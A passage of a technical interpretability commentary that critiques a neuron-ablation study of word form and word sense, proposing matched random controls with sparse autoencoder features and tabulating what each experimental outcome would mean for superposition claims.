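A fair comparison between ablations takes more than removing equal numbers of units. Ait Hou and Hwa removed 142 neurons in each group. Suppose an SAE has 24,576 features, of which 64 are active per token. A random set of 142 would contain only 0.37 active features per token on average ($142 \times 64 / 24{,}576$), so removing it would usually do nothing, and any group of features would look important by comparison. The random features should come from those active at the target word. Removing each group should also change the activation vector by a similar amount, because removing one strong feature can matter more than removing a hundred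 weak neurons.

### What each outcome would mean

| Outcome | Population claim | Unit claim | Causal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_{\text{lex}}$ of the original vectors stays above zero when clues come first | Confirms | Untouched | Untouched |
| $R_{\text{lex}}$ of the original vectors falls to zero or below when clues come first | Contradicts | Untouched | Untouched |
| $R_{\text{lex}}$ of the feature activations is zero or below | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
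| Trained dictionaries separate words from meanings, and random ones don't | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Word-identity features each use a few neurons, which are sense-blind | Untouched | Confirms | Untouched |
| Word-identity features each spread over most of the layer | Untouched | Counts against it | Untouched |
| Rotated axes give as many sense-selective units as the neurons do | Untouched | Contradicts | Untouched |
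| Removing word-sense features harms one sense more than removing word-identity features does | Untouched | Untouched | Supports it indirectly |
| On new sentences, sense-selective neurons matter no more than random ones | Untouched | Untouched | Contradicts |

The fourth outcome would show only that form and meaning have different directions. It would not refute the neuron study, because those directions could run along single neurons or across thousands of them.

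A dictionary would therefore help most by showing how many neurons each word-identity feature uses. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that a sense-blind neuron encodes a word's form, and so isn't evidence of superposition. If the feature for "bank" used three neurons, they would probably be right about those three. If it used 2,000, and thousands of other features used the same neurons, each neuron would carry a small part of many words and meanings, as superposition predicts. The wider spread seems more likely, since their probes could identify the word about equally well from any group of neurons.
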